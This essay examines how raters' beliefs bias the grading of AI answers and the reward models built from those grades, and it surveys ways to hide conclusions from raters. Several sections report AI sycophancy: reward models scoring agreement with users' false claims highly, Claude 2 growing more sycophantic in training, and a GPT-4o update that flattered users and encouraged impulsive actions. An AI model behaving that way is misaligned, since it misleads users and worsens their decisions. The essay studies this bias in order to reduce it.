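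Consistent arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones, and participants who completely believed a claim graded arguments for it about 1.2 points higher than those who completely disbelieved it. Participants who strongly agreed with a claim would therefore typically have given an inconsistent argument for it a higher grade than strong opponents gave a consistent one. This doesn't prove that belief matters more than quality in general, because worse arguments would have widened the gap in quality. Belief raised the grades of both kinds of argument by similar amounts, as it would if it only moved the threshold.

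In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it each read about two invented studies. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between students, so neither conclusion always had the better method. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. The table gives the average ratings of how well each study had been done, on a scale that ran from −8 to 8 in the original.

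| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both years, each side thought the study it agreed with was the better research. Scientific training doesn't seem to prevent this. Jonathan Koehler reported in 1993 that scientists also rated research more highly when its findings agreed with what they already believed.

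Lord and his colleagues also reported that reading mixed evidence made both sides more extreme, but this more famous finding has not held up well. They had asked students to describe how their own views had changed, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found the effect. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call genuine polarization "real but infrequent". In the three main experiments of *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock randomly varied the information that people received, and people on both sides moved towards the evidence. The later *Confronting core issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against people's most deeply held positions, and found polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

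So people can grade unwelcome evidence poorly and still learn from it. That is reassuring for public debate but less so for training AI, because developers collect the grades and never see whether the raters changed their minds.

Another possible remedy leaves the conclusion visible, so raters can still use it as a warning. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair did.

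### Rejecting an argument because its conclusion is false

Anyone who sees a proof that 1 = 2 knows it contains a mistake before they find the line that divides by zero. Evans and colleagues note that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. In the cigarette argument, the first premise is false because some addictive things are cheap. The students had been told to accept the premises, so they should not have rejected the argument. But a rater of AI answers is supposed to notice false premises, and an absurd conclusion is a good reason to look for one.

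Some researchers therefore object to calling every effect of belief a bias. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite a model by Hahn and Oaksford in which a rational reader's prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue that probability-based theories of reasoning don't need to set logic against belief.

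The more often a rater is right about conclusions, the more their disbelief should count against an argument. For example, a rater who is right 90% of the time might grade 100 sound arguments, which have true premises and valid steps and therefore true conclusions, and 100 unsound ones, half of which reach a true conclusion by luck. The rater would disbelieve the conclusions of 10 sound arguments and 50 unsound ones, so only 10 of those 60 arguments, or 17%, would be sound. The table shows the percentages for other raters.

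| How often the rater is right about conclusions | Chance the argument is sound if the rater disbelieves its conclusion | Chance it is sound if the rater believes its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 66% |
| 90% | 17% | 64% |
| 60% | 44% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A reliable rater's disbelief in a conclusion is strong evidence that the argument has a fault, but belief is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because bad arguments often reach true conclusions. Such a rater should check an argument carefully when its conclusion seems false, and only slightly less carefully when it seems true. A rater who does no better than chance at judging conclusions learns nothing from either reaction. Even a reliable rater learns from disbelief only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, not where it is or which of two arguments for the same conclusion is better.

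The calculation also assumes that the rater's belief is independent of the argument. If the rater and the AI model both got a false claim from the same newspaper, their agreement is evidence only of their shared source. Sycophancy causes a similar problem, because a model that has learned what raters believe can give its unsound arguments agreeable conclusions too, so the rater's agreement is no longer a sign of soundness.

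The defence is weakest when the argument is meant to test the belief itself, because a reader who uses the belief to discount opposing evidence then treats the discounted evidence as support for the belief. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, which is odds of 9 to 1, and reads ten equally good studies, five on each side. If each study should shift the odds by a factor of 3, the ten cancel out and the odds stay at 9 to 1. But if the reader marks down the five unwelcome studies so that each shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, the odds rise to 9 × (3 ÷ 1.5)⁵, or 288 to 1.

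The rater who dislikes roundabouts has neither excuse, because the rater's belief contradicts what the experts found, and the argument about side-on collisions was supposed to test that same belief.

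## How raters' bias passes into a trained model

One rater who prefers a weak argument against roundabouts has almost no effect on a model trained on many thousands of comparisons. Raters' mistakes do lasting harm to the model when they favor the same side, because averaging cancels out only mistakes that favor different sides.

### Adding agreement to the preference model

The Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent form, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

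$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

As before, r is an answer's score. The logistic function σ turns any difference t into a probability. Belief bias needs one more term:

$$P_i(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(q(a) - q(b) + w\,[m_i(a) - m_i(b)]\big)$$

P_i is the chance that rater i prefers answer a. The quality of an answer, q, is the score an unbiased rater would give it. The match m_i is 1 if the answer's conclusion agrees with what rater i believes and 0 otherwise. The weight w is how much agreement is worth to the rater, in the same units as quality. If w is 0, the rater is unbiased and the formula reduces to the standard one.

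Suppose answer A, which argues against the roundabout, is 0.5 worse in quality than answer B, and a biased rater's agreement with an answer's conclusion is worth 1. Every biased rater believes one of the two conclusions.

| Who compares the answers | Difference passed to σ | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased raters | −0.5 | 38% |
| Raters who share A's conclusion | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 62% |
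| Raters who share B's conclusion | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 18% |
| 70% share A's conclusion, 30% share B's | A mixture of the last two | 49% |
| 80% share A's conclusion, 20% share B's | A mixture of the last two | 53% |

Once about 72% of raters think roundabouts are dangerous, the worse argument, A, wins most of its comparisons. With 80% on its side, A wins 53%. The reward model gives each answer a single score regardless of who rated it, so it learns that A is better by 0.14, and its scores treat the majority's belief as a sign of quality. Hiring more raters from the same population would only measure the 53% more precisely, although a developer who knew what each rater believed could try to estimate w and remove it. With an evenly split panel, A wins 40% of the time, close to the unbiased 38%, but a developer can't assemble such a panel when nearly everyone holds the same mistaken belief.

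Balancing raters' views stops helping when the prompt reveals the user's view and the user is also the rater. Suppose half of all users write that they dislike roundabouts, half write that they like them, and each then rates the answers to their own question. The reward model can now use the prompt to predict which conclusion the user will prefer. It learns to favor answers that agree with the user, scoring A higher by 0.5 for the first group and B higher by 1.5 for the second.

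Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, distinguish two reasons why a rater might favour the user's side. The rater may share the user's misconception, or may find the agreeable answer more supportive even while thinking the user is wrong. They conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater then has the same misconceptions as the user. Separate raters would be less likely to share those misconceptions, but they could still reward an answer for being kind to the user.

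### How training enlarges a small lead

A lead of 0.14 sounds harmless. But the next stage of training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, and in an idealised version of that stage, the trained model's answers follow this rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The left side is the chance that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_base is the chance before this training. The reward model's score is r, and β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Suppose the model at first gives A and B equally often, and β is 5. Training on unbiased scores cuts A's share to 8%. The panel on which 80% share A's conclusion prefers A by only a slight majority, but training on its scores raises A's share to 67%, or to 94% if β is 20.

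Reward models sometimes favour agreement with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and reduced it on the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a model either more or less likely to endorse users' mistakes, depending on which answers score higher.

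Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the ratings unchanged. During training, the developer penalizes the model whenever it agrees with a user's false claim, just enough that it doesn't agree with such claims more often than it did before. They prove that this is the smallest change that would work, but do not test it on a trained model. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows that the claim is false. That is feasible for trivia, but much less so for the questions that outcome-blind rating is meant for, where nobody can check the answer.

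### How much do raters reward agreement?

The best-known measurement dates from the period of Claude 2 and GPT-4 and is now mainly of historical interest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) sampled 15,000 comparisons from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. This works like the preference model above, but has a separate weight for each feature.

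Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24. If agreement had only that weight in the roundabout example, A would win just 44% of comparisons even if every rater shared its conclusion. A bias of this size changes the winner only when the comparison is close. But this is an average over everyday requests, and the weight could be much larger on subjects that people feel strongly about. The regression also measured agreement with the user rather than with the raters, whose own beliefs were not in the data.

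Sharma and colleagues also tested raters who had no stake in the question. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers without internet access two answers to a user who believed one of them. One answer explained the mistake, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the figure was 95%, which suggests that the model was rewarding a fuller argument as well as agreement.

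Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

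A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives a more qualified picture because it separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI judge scored how agreeable each answer was in three datasets of human preferences, and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable answer won than lost, in percentage points.

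| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues had sampled HH-RLHF, whose raters were crowd workers who played the user. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right, where that preference is appropriate. But a reward model trained on many such cases may learn to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

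The largest figure in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. This supports the conjecture about users who rate answers to their own questions, but only weakly, because the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and raters. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no overall preference for agreement, so not every dataset of human ratings has this bias.

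### When users grade their own advice

OpenAI trained one GPT-4o update partly on users' own ratings. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal from users' ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

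Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of that reaction and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy they caused.

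*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) provides the controlled evidence that the OpenAI episode lacks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge personal disputes. Readers had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

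In three experiments, 2,405 people received advice that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Some imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the endorsing advice about 9–15% higher in quality. In the real conflicts, it also left them about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. A model trained on those ratings would learn to give the more harmful advice. This is one reason some researchers want raters to see simulated consequences before they grade.

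One of the experiments tested agreement and tone separately. Some participants read warm, human-sounding advice and others read neutral, machine-like advice, and each kind came in an endorsing and a critical version. Participants rated the endorsing advice as higher in quality than the critical advice, while tone had no significant effect. In this setting, people were mostly grading the verdict. The experiment had no neutral verdict for comparison, because readers tended to take attempts at neutrality as approval, so it can't show whether endorsement raised the ratings or criticism lowered them.

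A developer can hardly hide conclusions from ordinary users who rate a model's answers. Someone who asks whether to apologise to a friend wants the answer, and can't rate the advice without seeing it. A developer can hide conclusions from paid raters, but would have to discard the ratings that come from ordinary use or give them less weight. Better ratings also wouldn't remove sycophancy that arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

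### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

In the cases so far, raters had real opinions, but the wrong ones influenced the grade. Three papers from 2026 question whether ratings always record an opinion.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made one up on the spot, from whatever stood out, in another 14.

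Such errors did not cancel out in the harm ratings, as random errors would over many ratings. On average, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be more harmful by 13 points out of 100. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It's not clear that the new verdicts are better. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, which may explain part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

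In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice has been changed. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a new page. In 200 cases, that page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

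This shows that a rater's written explanation is poor evidence of why they chose an answer. A developer who hides the conclusion and asks raters to explain their grades could not rely on the explanations to confirm that the raters had judged the reasoning. The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary, since the two answers were no longer side by side and people may quickly forget unfamiliar text even if they had good reasons for their choice.

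Wu also measured how easily bad ratings go unnoticed when a reward model is trained on them. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing half of the labels left no information in them about which answer was better, yet the scores were not random. Their correlation with answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels.

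Raters' working conditions are another possible source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods labelling distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present this as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that it changes how raters compare AI answers. Their arithmetic does explain why a large workforce would not solve the problem if it exists:

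$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Here p₀ is the share of comparisons that an answer would win without strain, f is the fraction of ratings made under strain, and δ is how far strain moves the result. If 20% of ratings are affected and each is 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer, that answer gains 3 points overall, regardless of the number of raters. Shared conditions also make the raters less independent. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

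Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a shift, especially after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters' preferences change at once when their instructions or workload change. If preferences stay stable after accounting for topic and model version, the hypothesis loses support.

Hiding conclusions would not fix any of these faults. A rater with no view about two greetings has no conclusion to be biased by, and a rater who is swayed by the wording of a request will also be swayed by the wording of an argument. Repeating some items and comparing a rater's answers would catch more of these errors. But it would miss the bias that hiding conclusions is meant to prevent, because a rater who always marks down arguments for roundabouts gives consistent answers.

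### What raters can still reward when the conclusion is hidden

Even a rater with stable opinions may reward an answer for its length, its confident tone or its compliments to the user. These preferences need a separate term:

$$P_i(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(q(a) - q(b) + w\,[m_i(a) - m_i(b)] + c\,[s(a) - s(b)]\big)$$

The new symbol s measures some feature of style, such as length, and c is how much weight raters give that feature. If the rater can't see or guess the conclusions, the term with w disappears but the term with c remains. Suppose that A is also longer and more confident than B, and that this adds 0.6 in A's favor. With the conclusions hidden, the difference is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so A still wins 52% of comparisons despite being the worse argument. Style might count for more than before because raters would have less other information to judge by, though none of these studies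 tested that.

Reward models respond to style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a public reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. With other labelled features held equal, the model scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher than text that wasn't eloquent, and harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text. Training on HH-RLHF had reduced the reward for eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81, so human ratings do not always strengthen a model's preference for style. But when the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to contradict the human raters' choices.

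Length and confidence run through a whole argument, so removing its last sentence barely changes them. Flattery is harder to classify. Praise for a thoughtful question is a matter of style that an editor could delete, but telling users that they behaved well is the conclusion, and it need not appear in any one sentence. According to Stanford (2026), the models in Cheng and colleagues' study rarely wrote that the user was "right" and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language instead. Participants thought the sycophantic and critical models were equally objective, even though the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A rater who saw such an answer without its verdict would still read a calm and apparently fair account of one side of the dispute.

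## Ways to hide the conclusion or the result from a rater

Leakage makes it hard to hide an outcome from a rater. A developer can delete the outcome, reveal it later, or leave it visible and try to stop it from affecting the grade.

### Cutting the conclusion

The simplest method is to show the rater the question and the reasoning, but not the recommendation, and have them grade the reasoning. In the roundabout example, an editor would delete B's advice to build the roundabout and any aside such as "so the lights should go". However, the points about slower cars and minor bumps would still show which side B was on.

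Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how often an explanation gives away the answer it explains. They used two collections of explanations written by people. One covers common-sense questions with three possible answers, and the other covers pairs of sentences, where the answer is that the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. A small language model that read each explanation without the question picked the right answer about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence pairs. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time on both. Three of the researchers did the same task on 600 explanations, some of them written by a model. They agreed with the small model in 78% of cases about whether an explanation gave away the answer, so it is a rough substitute for a human reader. The explanations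 were short, and a long policy argument that weighs both sides might leak less.

A developer could discard the arguments that leak the conclusion, but they may be the better ones. Crowd workers rated leaking explanations of the sentence pairs 3.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.02 for the rest. Hase and colleagues found no stronger predictor of the ratings than leakage. Training a model to leak less helped only a little, in one case cutting the leakage rate from 86% to 75%.

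Replacing a conclusion with an anonymous label, such as "option X" for "roundabout," can also fail to hide it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave the possible answers anonymous labels, and AI observers used explanations to predict which answer a model would give. An "explanation" that only named the predicted category beat every real explanation method because it let the observers work out what the labels stood for.

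Cutting the conclusion also leaves the rater unable to say whether the argument proves its point. Evidence line-ups, a technique from forensic science, might help. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes how an examiner in a line-up has to match a trace from a crime scene to the right reference sample among several decoys. A rater could similarly see B's argument beside both possible recommendations and grade how well it supports each. The rater would then know what the argument might have to establish, but would also be reminded which recommendation they dislike.

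### How much bias leakage leaves behind

Suppose raters know that A and B recommend opposite things, guess which is which, and then act on the guess as if they were certain. Let p be the share of correct guesses, and let w again be how much agreement with a conclusion is worth to a rater. The answer that really agrees with the rater gains w when the guess is right and loses w when it is wrong, so its average advantage is:

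$$p\,w - (1-p)\,w = (2p-1)\,w$$

If raters guess correctly 75% of the time, about half of the original bias remains. The table applies this to raters who agree with A's conclusion. It keeps the earlier assumptions that A's argument is worse by 0.5 and that w is 1. Unbiased raters would choose A 38% of the time.

| Correct guesses | Average bias remaining | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
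| 60% | 20% | 45% |
| 75% | 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 80% | 58% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% |

Even with no leakage, A wins slightly more often than it would with unbiased raters, because raters who act on random guesses add noise that moves the result towards 50%.

With three possible conclusions, the share of the bias that remains is (3p − 1)/2. If human raters guessed the conclusion as well as Hase and colleagues' small model did and acted on their guesses, removing the answer would leave more than three-quarters of the bias on the common-sense questions and nearly all of it on the sentence pairs.

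Raters who know that they are only 75% sure might react half as strongly, which would leave half of a half, or 25%, of the bias. But an average guess rate of 75% can also arise when half of the arguments fully reveal their conclusions and the other half reveal nothing. Raters would have no reason to hold back on the arguments that reveal their conclusions, so 50% of the bias would remain. A developer therefore needs the guess rate for each argument as well as the average.

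### Asking raters to guess

A developer can measure leakage by asking raters which conclusion they think each argument supported and reporting how often they were right. Some clinical trials use the same check to find out whether patients or doctors have worked out who received the real treatment, but *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials never measure how well their blinding worked.

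*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares several ways of summarising the guesses. Bang's index is the share of people in a group who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly. If nobody may answer "don't know", this equals 2p − 1, where p is the share who guess correctly, which is the same quantity as the bias remaining in the roundabout example. As rules of thumb, researchers have used a strict limit of 0.2 and a looser one of 0.3, which correspond to 60% and 65% correct guesses.

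In one trial, cardiologists guessed whether an initial reading had come from an AI system or a human sonographer. For the AI's readings, they were right 557 times and wrong 427 times, and answered "don't know" 756 times. The blinding index was only 0.07, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Blinding was less successful in the trials behind *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, which tested a procedure on the lining of the womb. Among women who had the real procedure, 64% guessed correctly and 13% wrongly, for an index of 0.51. Among those who had the placebo, 52% guessed correctly and 29% wrongly, for an index of 0.23.

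A high rate of correct guesses in one group can be misleading. In another trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, but so did 19 of the 21 who received a sham version. Likewise, raters who assume that every AI answer favours roundabouts would always be right about B without learning anything from its argument. The developer therefore has to check raters' guesses about arguments on both sides.

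It also matters when raters are asked to guess the conclusion, because a rater who has to guess before grading will be thinking about it while grading. If they guess afterwards, they may reason backwards from a low grade to a conclusion they dislike. The researchers in the scratching trials randomly assigned women to guess early or late, and a developer could do the same with a sample of raters. For the main ratings, asking afterwards is safer because it can't affect the grade.

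### Matching arguments for opposite conclusions

A developer can also leave the conclusion visible and measure its effect. The developer gives raters arguments that use the same style of reasoning for opposite recommendations, then compares the grades. Answer A, for example, could be reversed to say that traffic lights must be unsafe because a driver in the next town had a bad crash at some last year and people find them confusing. The reasoning is equally weak in both versions, so if raters who dislike roundabouts give the original 5 out of 10 on average and the reversed version 2, the gap of 3 points estimates their bias. It works best if different raters grade the two versions, since anyone who sees both may notice the trick and make the grades match.

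This doesn't work for answer B. Traffic lights don't slow every car, so the same argument for keeping the lights would need a false premise, and raters would be right to mark it down. The method works for arguments that are weak for either conclusion, but a developer also needs to know how raters treat good arguments, which often rely on facts that favour one side.

A looser version gives raters the best available case for each side. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people chose between two possible answers to each question with help from a language model, and some also read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model's own guess was wrong. This exploratory analysis suggests that seeing both sides can make people less likely to follow a mistaken AI. It doesn't show that they would grade reasoning more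 fairly, because the participants were choosing answers rather than grading arguments.

### Grading first and seeing the conclusion afterwards

Forensic examiners need some information that may bias them. To match a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene, they have to look at the suspect's print, and they may then start to see its features in the smudge. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven features originally marked on the crime-scene print to fit Mayfield's better. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on examining evidence in a fixed order, partly because of this error.

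Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a strict procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Before seeing the suspect's print, the examiner studies the crime-scene print, documents its features and states how confident they are in that analysis. An earlier form of the procedure allowed any later change as long as the examiner documented it. Dror and colleagues also wanted limits, such as a cap on the number of changes, or a second examiner's blind review when the first wants to revise a judgment they had been sure of.

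For AI ratings, the rater would first see B's reasoning without the recommendation, grade it and state their confidence. Suppose the rater confidently gives it 7 out of 10, learns that B recommends the roundabout, and asks to lower the grade to 4. The software would keep both grades and the reason for the change. "Roundabouts are dangerous" suggests bias, but "I missed that B ignores the steep approach road" may be a valid correction. A second rater who hasn't seen the recommendation could check it. The developer would train the reward model on the first grade unless the second rater confirmed the correction.

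The software has to store the first grade because raters may not remember it. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps.

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports what 170 working fingerprint examiners changed under this kind of procedure. In 90.3% of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features on the crime-scene print after seeing the second print. The study produced only one false match, and the examiner had added almost all of its matching features after seeing the second print. Reviewers could have used a log of the changes to flag that case as unusual, but most of the correct matches also involved changes, so a change alone is weak evidence of a mistake.

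Other studies show why examiners need protection from biasing information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

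*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by William Thompson in which the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant details lead a forensic examiner to accept weaker evidence of a match. Thompson's model answers critics who say that context makes examiners more accurate. A rater who accepts weaker arguments for conclusions they agree with makes a similar mistake. However, Thompson's argument concerns information that is irrelevant to the task, and a rater's disbelief in a conclusion is sometimes good evidence of a flaw.

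Delaying the conclusion doesn't stop other material from giving it away. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence carries its own context, such as a handwriting sample whose words are incriminating. They also concede that documenting changes only makes bias easier to see and doesn't prevent it. A rater who changes little after the reveal may have been fair, may have already guessed the conclusion, or may have wanted to appear consistent.

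### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which a computer adds random noise or a hidden offset to the results, or scrambles their labels, so that researchers decide how to analyse the data without knowing whether each decision helps their hypothesis (Stanford News, 2015). They can do more analysis after seeing the true result, but they have to report it as "post-blind", and readers should give it less weight.

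*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes researchers who search for errors when a result disagrees with accepted theory and stop once it agrees, a danger familiar from the experiments on unwelcome arguments. UBC's *Blind Analyses* gives some evidence that this happens. Past measurements of four particle properties fit the averages of their own day (chi-squared, a measure of misfit, was 131) much better than the values physicists eventually accepted (250). Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, replies that the largest shifts came with big improvements in accuracy, so a change in measuring technique could explain them without any bias.

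Golub mainly objects that blinding makes it harder to find errors and follow up surprises. The KTeV experiment hid its result by adding a secret constant and randomly reversing the sign, so the researchers couldn't tell which way a correction had moved it. They had to restore the sign early to assess their errors properly. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) adds that blind analysis usually takes longer. It also describes an unwritten rule that researchers should change nothing after the reveal unless people would think them stupid not to. For example, they should investigate if every apparent dark matter particle arrived at midnight on the first Saturday of the month.

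These methods can't simply be copied for rating arguments. The physicists Klein and Roodman, whom Golub quotes, say that none of their techniques works when people inspect events one at a time, which is how raters work. But developers could use blind analysis themselves, for example when deciding which raters to exclude as unreliable. If the labels on the recommendations were scrambled, developers wouldn't know whether the exclusions helped or hurt answers that favour roundabouts.

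Hiding results from human judges may be easier when they are grading a method. A list of variables and a statistical model don't reveal what the analysis will find, whereas the argument about side-on collisions plainly favours a roundabout. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann describe a project that hid results in this way, in an article printed after MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a *Nature* essay that calls for wider use of blind analysis. In the project, 29 teams analysed the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers held varied opinions about the answer, and they rated the validity of one another's methods before seeing the results, much as some journals review studies with the results withheld. The project had no comparison group that knew the results, so it can't show whether hiding them made the ratings fairer.

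### Dividing the answer between two raters

A developer could have one rater score B's steps and another score only its recommendation, so that the argument couldn't influence the recommendation's score. The second rater might also have the experts' findings. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that AI-written arguments for or against an answer change how plausible people find it, even when the answer is wrong.

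Other fields also withhold information from some of the people involved. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blind analysis needs at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to analyse them. MacCoun told Stanford News that medical trials can have a monitoring team that sees the results and protects patients, while the analysts remain blind.

Neither rater checks whether the recommendation follows from the steps. If B argued well about this crossroads but recommended a roundabout at a different one, both raters might approve. A third person would have to check this after the other two had submitted their scores. The first rater can still guess the recommendation. If the second rater relies only on opinion, adding the two scores brings the dislike of roundabouts back into the total, so the developer should keep the scores separate unless the second rater has a reliable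 answer key.

### Choosing the raters

Raters can also see the whole answer if the developer chooses them so that their biases cancel out. The developer asks candidates for their views on roundabouts before grading starts, preferably days earlier and among unrelated questions. The developer then chooses equal numbers from each side, or only people with no opinion, and records the raters' views with their grades.

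If balanced recruitment is impossible, the developer can give the minority's grades more weight, but this makes the average less precise. Suppose 80 of 100 raters dislike roundabouts and 20 like them. If grades vary equally within both groups, giving each group's average equal weight produces a result only as precise as one from 64 evenly divided raters. With a split of 95 to 5, the result is only as precise as one from 19. Balancing also assumes that the two sides are equally biased, which they may not be.

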